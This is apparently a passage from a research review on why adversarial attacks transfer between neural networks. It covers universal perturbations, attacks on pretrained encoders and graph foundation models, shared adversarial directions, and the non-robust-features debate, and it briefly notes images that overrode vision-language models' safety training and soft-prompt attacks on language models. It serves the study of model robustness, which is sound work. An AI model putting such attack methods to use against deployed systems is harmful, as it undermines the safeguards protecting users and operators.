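The clearest record of how networks were initialized comes from a test by Naseer and colleagues, who split ImageNet in two and trained every network from scratch. Attacks still transferred to unseen classes, although the paper gives no noise baseline. This suggests that attacks can transfer between similar datasets even when the networks don't share weights. It doesn't show that an X-ray network trained from scratch would share weaknesses with a photograph network.

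The detectors and segmentation networks in the cross-task experiments may have the same problem as the bird classifiers, because they often start from ImageNet backbones. When an attack on an ImageNet classifier also damages a detector, the cause may be shared pretraining more than anything the two tasks require.

### Attacking a pretrained encoder directly

A more direct test is to attack a pretrained encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into features, and then measure the damage to networks fine-tuned from it. One attack from 2022 builds a universal perturbation for an encoder that learned without labels. The perturbation raises the activations of the encoder's early layers, because fine-tuning should change those least. The attacker doesn't need to know which tasks the fine-tuned networks will perform.

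Success in such a test shows that weaknesses can survive fine-tuning, but not that inheritance is the only cause. The same perturbation might also fool unrelated networks, since many networks respond strongly to edges and textures. To measure the effect of inheritance, researchers would need to apply the perturbation to networks that perform the same tasks but have no connection to the encoder, then compare the damage with that done to the fine-tuned networks.

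X-Transfer, the universal attack that Huang and colleagues built on a pool of CLIP models, extends the idea to many encoders. At each step it attacks only a small group selected from the pool, so one pattern can be optimized against many surrogates with a manageable amount of compute.

Different CLIP models don't necessarily share weights, so inherited weights may not explain all of X-Transfer's success against models outside the pool. But the models' training data may overlap, and every target was a CLIP model or contained one. The reported transfer across data, domains, models and tasks could therefore come from a weakness specific to CLIP. To test for a more general weakness, researchers could apply the same patterns to equally accurate networks that learned from labels alone.

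### One text encoder, several kinds of graph

Research outside vision shows that sharing an entire encoder is not always enough for attacks to transfer. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as research papers joined by citations or people joined by social ties. A graph foundation model converts many graphs into a shared representation, then processes them with one pretrained network.

Kumar and Mishra (2026) attacked six graph foundation models in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*. Two of the models, ZeroG and OFA, represent each node's text as a list of numbers and compare it with a similar list for each class. In one experiment, the researchers built a single perturbation on Cora, a citation graph, and applied it unchanged to the representations of other graphs. The table gives the success rate, defined here as the share of clean accuracy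 that the attack removed.

| Model | Graph attacked | Kind of graph | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroG | Citeseer | Citations | 0.72 |
| ZeroG | PubMed | Citations | 0.01 |
| ZeroG | Instagram | Social network | 0.20 |
| ZeroG | Reddit | Social network | 0.05 |
| OFA | PubMed | Citations | 0.43 |

The perturbation built on Cora did no better on Reddit than a random one, which scored 0.055, even though all the graphs in the ZeroG rows pass through the same text encoder. Reddit wasn't inherently hard to attack, because perturbations built for its own nodes reached a success rate of 1.00, although possibly with a larger budget. These results contradict Kumar and Mishra's general claim that "One shared space means one shared weakness".

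Kumar and Mishra say that the attack transfers between citation graphs but not to social networks. PubMed doesn't fit, since it is also a citation graph and attack success for ZeroG there was only 0.01. The high figure for Citeseer is also questionable. In a related test, the model labelled only 27% of Citeseer's papers correctly before any attack, which they consider chance level. A 72% fall from there would leave about 8%. That could happen if the perturbation pushed most papers towards one small class, which would be weak evidence of a shared vulnerability.

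How the model processes the representation matters as well. ZeroG standardises its node representations, which includes subtracting their mean. If an attacker adds the same shift v to every node's representation z, the mean z̄ rises by v too, so

(z + v) − (z̄ + v) = z − z̄,

and the shift disappears. OFA doesn't standardise in this way, and Kumar and Mishra give this as the reason it is more exposed. But the same reasoning makes ZeroG's 0.72 on Citeseer hard to explain, and they don't reconcile the two results. They also tested OFA with a substitute for its trained decoder and ZeroG with some components turned off.

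A second experiment compared two universal perturbations built on Cora with the same budget. One could use every direction in the representation, while the other could use only the 16 main directions of the shared space. At the larger of the two budgets tested, the unrestricted perturbation had a success rate of 0.76 on Cora, compared with 0.51 for the restricted one. On PubMed, the unrestricted perturbation's success rate was only 0.06, about the same as a random perturbation's, while the restricted one's was 0.22. Some of the perturbation's effect therefore carried over along directions that the graphs share, but most of it did not. A comparison with 16 randomly chosen directions would show whether the shared directions transfer better than arbitrary ones.

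In both experiments, the attacker changed the model's internal representation directly. There may be no edit to a node's text that would produce the same change, so the results are about how attacks transfer and don't demonstrate a practical attack.

### A control that would separate the explanations

Shared pretraining is not enough for attacks to transfer. The ZeroG results show this within one model. Liu and colleagues found weak transfer between CLIP and a detector fine-tuned from it, which shows the same for two related networks.

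Shared pretraining doesn't seem to be necessary for transfer either, judging by the divided ImageNet and CIFAR-100 results. That evidence is weaker, though, because it covers only ordinary photographs and the CIFAR-100 classifier's origin is uncertain. For domains as different as X-rays and photographs, no experiment described here rules out shared pretraining as the cause of transfer.

The most useful control would repeat the X-ray experiment with four surrogates of the same architecture.

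| Starting weights | Trained on X-rays? | What its attack would measure |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Yes | The original effect, with inheritance |
| ImageNet | No | The strength of the ancestor alone |
| Random | Yes | What a network learns from X-rays alone |
| Random | No | The effect of the architecture without any training |

For each surrogate, the researchers would train a generator on the same X-rays and use it to attack ImageNet networks whose weights were not used to build the surrogates. They would repeat each condition several times and compare the results with noise and randomly chosen regular patterns at the same budget. The two surrogates should also diagnose about equally well, because otherwise a difference in transfer could reflect a difference in quality.

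If the X-ray network that started from random weights produced attacks as strong as those from the network that started from ImageNet weights, inheritance would not be needed to explain the 2019 result. If its attacks were no stronger than those from the untrained network, X-ray training would have contributed nothing that transfers, and the 2019 result would depend on ImageNet pretraining. A result in between would show how much each contributes.

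Training the control networks from scratch should be feasible. He, Girshick and Dollar (2019) found in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-Training* that object detectors trained from random weights performed as well as those pretrained on ImageNet, provided they trained for longer, even with 10% of the training data. The X-ray collection is large enough to try this, but the bird dataset may not be. To test BIA's claim, researchers could use a larger dataset such as Places365 and attack two versions of each scene classifier, one fine-tuned from ImageNet and one trained from scratch.

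## Do networks share the same adversarial directions?

Networks trained on the same data often share some adversarial directions, but the number depends heavily on their architecture and on the size of the perturbation. A direction is adversarial if moving an image far enough along it changes the network's answer. Researchers have counted these directions, measured the gaps between networks' decision boundaries and proved that accurate classifiers share some perturbations. Nearly all of this work compares networks that learned the same task, which leaves open whether networks from different domains share many directions.

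### How many directions fit around one gradient?

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked for perturbations that all fool a network on the same image and are perpendicular to one another. They started from the gradient of the surrogate's loss, g, which is the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. Other directions raise it more slowly. A perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about

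ε × α × ‖g‖,

where α is the perturbation's alignment with the gradient, meaning the cosine of the angle between them. Here ε limits the perturbation's overall length (its ℓ2 norm) instead of the change at each pixel.

Their lemma gives the largest number of perpendicular directions, k, that can all have an alignment of at least α. It is

k = 1/α², rounded down,

or the number of dimensions in the image if that is smaller. The limit follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squares of the gradient's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most ‖g‖². Each of the k squares is at least α²‖g‖², so k can't exceed 1/α². An attacker reaches the limit by arranging the directions evenly around the gradient, as the three edges at a cube's corner surround its diagonal. Each edge has an alignment of 1/√3 with the diagonal, and 1/α² is 3.

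Suppose that moving an image a distance of 1 along the gradient is just enough to fool the network. With a budget of 5, a direction needs an alignment of only 1/5 with the gradient, so 25 perpendicular directions work, and a budget of 10 raises the count to 100. (The paper prints the formula for the required alignment upside down, but the lemma only makes sense this way round.) A large count therefore doesn't mean that a network has many separate weaknesses. Even a two-class linear classifier, whose gradient always points the same way, would have 25 adversarial directions with a budget of 5.

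The same rule holds when the budget limits the change to each pixel. An appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) considers patterns that move every pixel up or down by the full budget. An attacker can find 16 perpendicular patterns that each raise the loss, on average, a quarter as much as the best pattern does.

### The counts on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a budget of 5. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, this budget changes each pixel by about 18% of its range, compared with 4% for the budget of 10 levels common in the experiments on photographs. The table gives averages per image. Its last two columns show how often random combinations of the directions, scaled to the full budget, fooled each network.

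| Networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Combinations that fool the surrogate | Combinations that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

More than half of the adversarial directions transferred between the fully connected networks, but only about 15% did between the convolutional ones. The fully connected pair was unusually similar, since the surrogate was a shallower version of the target. Some images were far more vulnerable than others, and the most vulnerable had over 200 adversarial directions.

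The combinations transferred much better than the individual directions, probably because they were more closely aligned with the gradient. To fit in as many directions as possible, the method chooses ones that are only weakly aligned with the gradient, so each may barely cross the surrogate's boundary. With 15 directions, each has an alignment of about 0.26, while a random combination with positive weights typically has an alignment of 0.7 to 0.9. The researchers presumably used positive weights, because otherwise about half of the combinations would have pointed against the gradient and lowered the loss.

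The search method also affects the count. A method that looked for perturbations only where the network is exactly linear found an average of 2.58 directions on the fully connected surrogate, of which 0.45 transferred. On DREBIN, a dataset for detecting Android malware, the researchers found 42 separate sets of up to 10 features that fooled the surrogate when altered, and 22 of those sets also fooled the target.

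Later work often cites the figure of 25 without these conditions. For example, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses about 25 dimensions as a general estimate for transferable adversarial examples, and gives this as a reason that testing a system against all of them may be infeasible. The convolutional networks shared about two dimensions, and they are closer to the image classifiers that most transfer attacks target.

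### How far apart are the decision boundaries?

Attacks should transfer easily between two networks that have nearly the same decision boundaries. To test how close the boundaries of different models are, Tramèr and colleagues moved each test image in a straight line until a model's prediction changed, then compared the distances across models. They used three kinds of direction: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest image of another class, and towards a random point that the model classified differently.

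In all three kinds of direction, the boundaries of most pairs of models were closer to each other than either was to the image. For example, in the direction of the nearest image of another class, a logistic regression model's boundary was about 4 units from the image, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it. The main exception was attacks built on a support vector machine, where the gaps between boundaries in adversarial directions were much larger.

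For a neural network, the average distance to its boundary in adversarial directions was 1.64, and the average gap to another network's boundary was 0.32, so a perturbation of about 2 would usually cross both. Adversarially training the target widened the gap to 0.63, but both boundaries were still well within the budget of 5.

The boundaries were also close in directions unrelated to attacks, so the models had apparently learned to divide the images into classes in much the same way. Training on the same labelled digits would explain this. The similarity is no reason to expect the boundary of a network that diagnoses pneumonia to lie near that of a network that recognises goldfinches.

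### A perturbation taken from the data alone

Some transferable perturbations require no surrogate. To attack models that tell 3s from 7s, Tramèr and colleagues subtracted the average image of one class from that of the other. They then moved each test image a distance of 4 along this direction, towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

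They also proved a condition under which this attack transfers. They treated a classifier as a set of features followed by a linear decision. If the decision depends strongly enough on the difference between the classes' average features, and if moving the pixels along the line between the average images moves the features in roughly the corresponding direction, the attack will fool the classifier on at least some images. The linear, quadratic and fully connected models met the condition. The convolutional network did not, but the attack still fooled it on 24% of images.

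The perturbation depends on which classes the models separate. The difference between an average 3 and an average 7 is useful against any model that distinguishes those digits by their overall shape, but there is no obvious reason it would affect a bird classifier.

### A dataset on which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues also built a counterexample to the idea that adversarial examples always transfer between accurate but fragile models. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, attacks transferred between a linear model and a quadratic one more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels at the centre of each image, allowing negative values, so that the two had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s.

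The product of the two pixels now predicts the label perfectly. A quadratic model can compute products, so it learned to use this one. A linear model can only add up weighted pixels, so it relied on the shape of the digit instead.

Both models remained easy to fool, but with different attacks. Standard attacks on the digit's shape fooled the linear model. To fool the quadratic model, the attack changed the signs of the centre pixels so that their product also changed sign. Neither attack worked on the other model, and fooling both required adding the two perturbations together. Models can therefore learn the same task from the same images and still have different weaknesses if they rely on different features. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether this ever happens with natural data.

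### A theorem about shared perturbations

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that two accurate classifiers must share perturbations under three assumptions:

- A smooth generator produces the images. It turns a list of random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, into a picture, and a small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the picture.
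- The two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of these pictures.
- No class is too common. Its share of the pictures plus δ is at most one half.

Suppose that moving the random numbers a certain distance moves the picture at most L times as far. Then the share of pictures for which a single perturbation of length at most η changes both classifiers' answers is at least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(η/L)²/2) − 2δ.

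If η is 2L and the classifiers disagree on 5% of pictures, the share is at least 73%.

The proof relies on the fact that, for a normal distribution in many dimensions, if a region has a probability of at least one half, almost every random point is close to it. If both classifiers label a picture as a dog, there is usually a nearby picture that neither labels as a dog, because the third assumption ensures that such pictures make up at least half of the total. Changing the first picture into the second therefore changes both labels.

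The size of these perturbations relative to the pictures depends on how many random numbers the generator uses. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the pictures so that their typical length is about the square root of that number. With L equal to 1, a perturbation of length 2 is 20% as long as a typical picture made from 100 numbers, but 2% as long as one made from 10,000.

The theorem shows that a shared perturbation exists for most pictures, but not that an attack on one classifier would find it. The perturbation may also differ from picture to picture, so it need not follow any common direction. Because the proof moves to another picture that the generator can produce, the altered picture may really show something other than a dog. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge a similar consequence, that small perturbations would fool people too if natural images came from a smooth generator with many random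 inputs.

### What transfer between domains would require

Tramèr and colleagues compared models trained on the same images for the same task, and Fawzi and colleagues assumed that the classifiers almost always agree on the same images. A chest X-ray network and a photograph classifier meet neither condition. To extend the results to them, we also need to assume that when both networks receive the target's images, the pixel changes that disturb the surrogate also disturb the target.

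This premise may well be partly true, since attacks did transfer between networks trained on separate subsets of ImageNet. Researchers could test it more directly by giving an X-ray network and an ImageNet network the same photographs, finding the direction that most disturbs each network's features, and measuring the cosine between the two directions. For colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.003. Smooth patterns can overlap more than that by chance, so an untrained network of the same architecture would make a better baseline than random directions.

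### Do transferred attacks occupy a small subspace?

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, built a much larger collection of 264 transfer attacks by combining 24 publicly available models with 11 attack methods. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network to resist these attacks using only four of them, one from each of four groups of models: ordinary models, those trained to resist small changes at every pixel (ℓ∞), those trained to resist perturbations of limited overall length (ℓ2), and those trained to resist image corruption such as blur. The network's accuracy was 90.3% on those four attacks and 88.6% against the strongest of all 264.

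Sitawarin and colleagues suspected that the defence generalised so well because the attacks lie in a low-dimensional space. They tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between the perturbations that different attacks produced for the same image. The average was 0.23 within the ℓ∞ group and 0.24 within the ℓ2 group, but only 0.04 among the ordinary models. CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, and the average over many unrelated pairs would be close to zero. The ordinary models' perturbations therefore seem to have only a little in common.

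They also used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of points. For the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. But they show this for only three images, and each of these groups contains 44 attacks, made with 11 related methods on four models. A group of 44 attacks can vary in at most 43 directions, so 15 is less striking than it would be out of 3,072 possible directions. The analysis also treats each image separately, so it doesn't show that different images share directions.

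Other results are evidence against a single shared set of attacks, even on one dataset. Leaving the ℓ2 model out of training reduced accuracy against the strongest attack from 88.6% to 60.1%, and leaving out the corruption-trained model reduced it to 56.9%. Training against the ℓ2 model alone gave over 80% accuracy against attacks from the ℓ∞ group, while training against an ℓ∞ model gave little protection against attacks from the ℓ2 group.

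The finished defence also resembles the counterexample with two altered pixels. It labelled 96.1% of unaltered images correctly and resisted most transferred attacks, but an attack computed on the network itself reduced its accuracy to zero. It must have had adversarial directions that the 264 attacks did not exploit. Sitawarin and colleagues had trained it to resist transfer, so we can't infer from it how often networks differ in this way without that training.

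### Low rank is a different claim

In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), "low-rank" describes the structure within each perturbation. One colour channel of a perturbation is a grid of numbers, and its rank is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to that grid. Each simple pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. When the researchers rebuilt perturbations from the strongest 20% of these patterns, the median perturbation length needed to fool the network rose only from 2.27 to 2.44.

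This shows that most perturbations have a fairly simple layout, but two networks can have simple perturbations in different directions. For example, horizontal and vertical stripes both have rank 1, yet they can be perpendicular as vectors.

In a part of the study more relevant to transfer between domains, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, on a reference model's gradients. They restricted a query-based attack on another model to the patterns the autoencoder could produce. For one such attack on ImageNet, this reduced the median perturbation length from 10.55 to about 4. They report that the method still helps when the reference model and its images differ substantially from the target model and its images, as when they used pictures of faces to attack bird classifiers.

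The networks may therefore share a useful region to search. But the attacker still queries the target to find which direction in that region works, so the result doesn't show that the surrogate's own adversarial directions transfer. Much of the gain might come from restricting the search to smooth patterns, since the original attack could search every pattern, including fine noise. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) goes further by assuming that different models share a subspace, which it uses to build an attack on three-dimensional shapes.

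### How much depends on the image?

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained a surrogate model and 100 target models on the same dataset with the same architecture, changing only the random starting weights. For each image, they made 100 different adversarial examples on the surrogate and recorded what share of the targets each one fooled.

| Dataset | Average share of targets fooled | Standard deviation within an image | Standard deviation over all examples |
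|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

The number of targets fooled varied much more between examples made from different images than between examples made from the same image. On CIFAR-10, the overall standard deviation is close to 0.48, the highest possible for an average of 0.36, so most examples must have fooled either nearly all of the targets or nearly none. Shared directions alone don't easily explain this. A simpler explanation is that some images lie close to every network's boundary, so many different perturbations work on them, as with the digits that had over 200 adversarial directions.

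The surrogate's random starting weights also mattered. Katzir and Elovici made matching sets of adversarial examples on two surrogates with different starting weights and checked whether each pair had the same result on each target. The results agreed 80% of the time, but mostly because neither example fooled any target. When they excluded examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%.

They conclude that an attacker can't reliably predict whether a particular example will work, and that transfer is therefore much less of a threat than people believe. That makes sense for an attacker who must succeed every time, but not for one who can try many images. Their attack searches along the surrogate's boundary and stops very close to it. If the target's boundary is even slightly farther away, such an example will fail, so the low transfer rates may be partly due to the attack.

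### Attacks on pixels and attacks on activations

The attacks described so far all change the input. An attacker with access to a network's internals can instead perturb its activations directly. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, call these "data-space" and "representation-space" attacks, respectively, and argue that only data-space attacks usually transfer.

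They illustrate the difference with two networks that give identical outputs. The first computes a list of H features, φ(x), and multiplies them by weights w to get its output:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second network mixes the same features differently, using Q⁻¹φ(x) with weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any change to the pixels affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds δ to each network's features, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ.

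Suppose there are only two features, and the output depends only on the first. An attacker who subtracts 2 from the first feature lowers the output by 2. If the second network stores the same two features in the opposite order, subtracting 2 from its first feature changes the one that doesn't affect the output, so the output stays the same.

Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation or reflection. Let R be the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first, for the strongest attack of a given length on the first. R averages zero and is as likely to be negative as positive, so the attack helps the second network half the time. The chance of a large effect in either direction falls rapidly as the number of features grows:

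P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

With 512 features, the effect on the second network is typically about 4% of the effect on the first and has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching 20%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't differ by random rotations, so the bound illustrates the problem more than it predicts actual transfer rates.

### The test on image classifiers

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which differed only in their random seeds and reached about 95% accuracy. They used 20 images from one class to optimise a universal perturbation that would make the networks choose one other class. They optimised it on one, three, five or seven of the networks, and added it either to the pixels or to the activations at one of several layers.

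The pixel perturbations worked almost as well on the other networks as on the surrogates. The activation perturbations fooled the surrogates but rarely the other networks, even with more surrogates or a larger perturbation budget. Those applied at the first layer transferred somewhat better, perhaps because the networks' features were still similar there.

The contrast is clear, but the test was narrow and used large budgets, from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget allowed a change of 64 levels out of 255. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the pixel attacks would transfer as well at the budgets used in most transfer studies.

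Attacks on activations can transfer between networks with similar features. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on three different datasets, saving 13 versions, and attacked them with "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers fed to the model in place of words. These attacks often transferred between versions, whose internal features had average cosine similarities above 0.9. They rarely transferred between independently developed models, whose similarities were below 0.05. This supports the idea that networks inherit weaknesses from a shared starting model, although it doesn't show how much this contributes to transfer between image classifiers.

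Gupta and colleagues also use the distinction to explain why, in earlier studies, images that overrode one vision-language model's safety training failed to work on others. They argue that text is such a model's real input and that an image acts more like a change to its activations. But by their own definitions, altering an image is an attack on the input. Such an attack would transfer perfectly in their mathematical example, so the failures must come from differences in how the models process images.

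### Why attacks with a feature loss can still transfer

The result is compatible with the success of BIA, dispersion reduction and other attacks that disrupt a surrogate's intermediate features. Those attacks use the surrogate's features only to decide which pixels to change. The target receives the altered image and computes its own features from it, so these are attacks on the input in the terms used by Gupta and colleagues.

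Their example of two identical networks, in which the second network's features are a rotated version of the first's, shows how this can work. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so a pixel change that moves the first network's features a long way moves the second's just as far. Nakka and Salzmann's loss depends on that distance and BIA's depends on an angle, so each loss would have the same value in both networks.

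The internal representations of separately trained networks differ by more than a rotation, and a pixel change that disrupts one network's features may hardly affect another's. But for an attack to transfer, the two networks only need to respond to the same change in the picture, even if they store the feature in different places.

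## Do transferable perturbations reflect the data or the networks?

Transferable perturbations seem to reflect both, in proportions that depend on how the attacker builds them. Perturbations made for one image at a time largely alter faint patterns that predict labels in the training data. Universal perturbations, which the outputs of some attack generators closely resemble, carry much less of that information. They seem to work mainly by producing a response in the network that is strong enough to outweigh its response to the image.

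### Two accounts and their predictions

On the first account, the weakness comes from the data. A dataset contains faint patterns that predict its labels. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an attacker fools a network by altering them. Two networks share a weakness if the same patterns help with both tasks, so attacks should transfer better between datasets that have more of these patterns in common.

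On the second account, the weakness comes from properties that networks develop regardless of their training data. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters across the whole image, so a repeated pattern may disturb it whether it classifies birds or X-rays. If this account is right, perturbations should still transfer when the data is unrelated, but less well when the architecture changes.

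| Networks compared | If the data are the cause | If shared habits are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, different architectures | Strong transfer | Weaker transfer |
| Unrelated data, same architecture | Little transfer | Strong transfer |

Neither account fully explains the results so far. NAT's best-ranked generator fooled convolutional ImageNet networks far more often than it fooled transformers that classify the same photographs, which suggests that architecture matters. But the generator trained on X-rays to fool ChexNet barely beat noise on the ImageNet network with the same architecture, so a shared architecture isn't enough for transfer either.

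### Patterns that predict labels but are easy to reverse

The best-known version of the data account comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

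E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the dataset. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst permitted perturbation δ of every image:

E[min_δ y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature predicts the correct class on unmodified images but not under attack. Suppose y × f(x) averages 0.3. If an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1 on any image, the average stays at 0.2 or more and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image, the average becomes −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class.

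Both averages depend on a particular set of images and labels. A pattern that helps a network detect pneumonia may not help identify birds, so the definition gives no reason to expect X-rays and photographs to share non-robust features.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which small perturbations are what connects the pictures to their labels:

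1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary trained network labels it a cat.
3. Store it with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on the stored images and test it on ordinary, unaltered pictures.

If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network should learn nothing useful about real cats. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

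| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random labels, the perturbation may slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, and the network could learn from those. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the version in the last row to rule this out. Every dog in it is labelled a cat, so a network that relied on visible features would call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than chance. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, is therefore stronger evidence than the random-label result that perturbations contain patterns that help to classify real images.

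To connect these patterns to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label images, which they had perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. They conclude that attacks transfer when two networks learn similar non-robust features. But they tested only five architectures, and those that process images much as ResNet-50 does might score high on both measures for that reason. All five also learned from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show what happens between domains.

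The data account can still explain why generators trained on paintings fool photograph classifiers in the image-shift setting. Engstrom and colleagues discuss an experiment by Eric Wallace in which a network learned to recognise MNIST's handwritten digits from mislabelled clothing pictures in the Fashion-MNIST dataset. In their view, the labels in such experiments pass on the features an earlier network had learned. An ImageNet surrogate could likewise pass on ImageNet's patterns to a generator through its responses to paintings, even if paintings and photographs have no weaknesses in common.

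### Adversarial examples that neither transfer nor teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. He attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and used ten more ResNet-18s, trained from different random weights, to steer the attack away from anything they had in common. His attack minimises

L(f, x′, t) + (1/10) Σ_i L(f_i, x′, y),

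where L is the classification loss, f is the network under attack and f_i are the ten others. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class t, while the second keeps the others on the correct class y.

The table compares this attack with PGD at ε = 8. The last two rows repeat the fixed-label experiment, with each class relabelled as the next one on the list.

| Measure | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
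|---|---|---|
| Targeted success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Targeted success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's accuracy on ordinary images, true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's accuracy on ordinary images, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels and learned almost nothing from the perturbations. The weaknesses these examples exploited were specific to the attacked network, since even networks with the same architecture and training data didn't share them.

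The PGD column also supports the data account less than the original experiment did. The new network learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations, whereas Engstrom and colleagues say that their networks relied more on the perturbations. When Nakkiran limited the perturbation's overall length instead of the change per pixel, the network learned more from the perturbations, with 33.2% accuracy on true labels and 27.3% on shifted ones. How much a network can learn from perturbations evidently depends on how their size is limited.

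Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from about −1 to +1, and a linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 at every pixel. Nakkiran then trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 images, including mislabelled ones. But changes of only 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network, so the weakness came from overfitting the wrong labels.

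Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also regard Nakkiran's results as support for their account of transfer, since the examples from which networks learned nothing were also the ones that failed to transfer. When they added his dataset to their plot of learning against transfer, it fell close to the existing trend.

This is a fair reading, but it doesn't separate the two accounts. Nakkiran's attack avoids everything the ten other networks have in common, including anything they share because they are all ResNet-18s. The shared features it avoids could therefore come from the data, the architecture or both.

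The two accounts are not clearly separate. Nakkiran objects that for every robust feature one can define a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data, so the definition of a non-robust feature depends on which functions a network can learn. Engstrom and colleagues accept that only certain architectures may be able to learn the useful patterns that cause adversarial examples. In that case, the data would supply the patterns and the architecture would determine which ones a network learns. That could explain why attacks from convolutional networks transfer poorly to transformers.

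### Do the features survive a different kind of training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns. They compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that need no labels:

- Contrastive learning (SimCLR) trains a network to give similar features to different versions of the same picture.
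- Masked image modelling (MAE) trains it to fill in missing patches.
- Diffusion (DDPM) trains it to remove noise from a picture.

They first built datasets with another technique from Ilyas and colleagues. To make a non-robust stand-in for a picture, they took an unrelated picture and changed it slightly until its features in an ordinary classifier were similar to those of the first picture. For the robust version, they used an adversarially trained classifier and allowed changes of any size. They trained a network on each dataset with each training method, added a linear classification layer, and tested the result on ordinary images. The scores below are for Tiny-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Each score is the network's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a network trained with the same method on the original images.

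| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Masked image modelling also gained little from non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score among the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, much like a meaningless marker planted in the training images.

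They also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels. The next table gives the accuracy of new networks trained on those features, apparently on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%.

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked modelling | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked modelling | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
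| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each kind of feature was most useful to the method it came from, but the masked-modelling features helped contrastive learning almost as much as they helped masked modelling.

These results may reflect the learners more than the features. In the non-robust datasets, the visible content of each picture is unrelated to its label. Training without labels therefore doesn't favour the faint pattern that predicts the label over the visible content. A low score shows that the method doesn't use the pattern, which could still be informative. Even so, an attacker can't fool a network by altering a pattern it doesn't use.

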